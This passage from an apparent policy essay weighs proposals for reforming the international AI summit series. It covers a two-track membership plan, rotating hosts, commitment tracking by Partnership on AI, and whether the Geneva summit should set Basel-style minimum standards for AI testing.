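A group of this size could negotiate in detail, and it includes China, which the network of safety institutes does not. But it leaves out most of the people an AI disaster could affect. No African or Latin American country is on the list, not even Kenya, which belongs to the testing network. Indonesia has signed four summit texts but would also be in Track 2, leaving Singapore as the only Southeast Asian state in the core group. Singapore could consult its neighbours, especially as it chairs ASEAN in 2027, but it would have no duty to speak for them.

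**Hosting.** The summit would rotate between regions, and Track 1 countries in each region could bid to host it two years in advance. A host would have more time to prepare and would have to show that it had the money. The authors recognised that bidding could favour rich countries and create political tensions.

Their proposal also has a problem they do not seem to have noticed. If Africa were one of the regions, no country on the list could bid when its turn came. Switzerland is not on the list either, so it could not have hosted the Geneva summit, even though the proposal calls for neutral venues that would suit the major AI powers.

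Some of this has happened without a formal rule. The Swiss officials described an informal version of the troika that the memo recommends, and by February 2026 Switzerland and the Emirates were both set to host future summits. Informal cooperation is easier to start than a bidding system, but a future host could ignore it.

For continuity, the proposal was to keep a small core team and have ministers and technical experts meet between summits to check on earlier promises. This would make it harder for a new host to drop an awkward subject without explanation, as France did with the risk thresholds. But governments would have to pay for the team and give up some control.

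Partnership on AI has offered to do part of this work from outside. Several large technology companies founded the non-profit, and its members now include researchers and civil society groups. After the New Delhi summit, it promised in *Building Momentum* to track the commitments made at all the summits and report how far governments and companies had carried them out. It also planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss organisers.

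Such a record would be valuable because groups like METR and the Midas Project have mainly tracked the companies' safety promises, and nobody consistently tracks those made by governments. It would also be cheap and would not need every government's approval. But Partnership on AI would be judging some of the companies that helped create it, so it would need to publish its criteria and evidence.

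Vague promises are harder to track. A tracker can check whether a company has published data on how people use its models, as several promised in New Delhi, but there is little to check when a government has agreed to "take note" of a voluntary charter. Marking such a promise as kept could make the summits look more successful than they are.

### What should the summits be for?

The argument over reform is about what the summits should be for. Some people want a small forum on severe risk, while others want a large one on development and access to AI. Some European officials have considered asking governments to end the series and work through the UN and other existing bodies.

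Andrey is among those who want a forum on severe risk. He compares AI with nuclear energy, dangerous chemicals and large banks, for which countries already have international rules or standards. His most useful comparison is with banking, because supervisors meet in Basel to agree on minimum standards that have no legal force until each country adopts them. Countries could agree on similar standards for AI in Geneva without waiting for a treaty.

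Banking supervisors can usually demand information from a bank and punish it for breaking the rules, but Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine a model. An international standard would help much more if governments gave their own testers that right.

India tried hardest to hold the broader kind of summit. Most countries have no frontier developers, so they have little reason to attend if the discussion is only about controlling other countries' companies. Schneider likewise said he wanted AI to improve the lives of as many people as possible. But AI for Good and many UN agencies already work on practical uses of AI. A summit about access would be easier to defend if rich countries paid for some of that access.

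The case for closing the series is that the UN already includes everyone and that small ministries cannot keep up with so many meetings. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* argues for strengthening international organisations instead of sidelining them, though it does not call for closing the series. But the American government has attacked the UN Dialogue while continuing to attend the summits. If governments closed the series now, they would lose one of the few broad forums on AI that the United States still joins, without gaining any new power at the UN.

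The two-track proposal is the best answer to this dispute, though its core group should be open to more countries. Governments that want to improve testing could agree on a detailed text without persuading all 90 New Delhi signatories, while a wider group worked on access. Seoul is a partial precedent, because ministers and companies each had their own text there. Switzerland could ask willing governments to sign separate minimum standards in Geneva, publish their names and let others join later. These standards would get fewer signatures than the New Delhi text, but each signatory would be committing to more.
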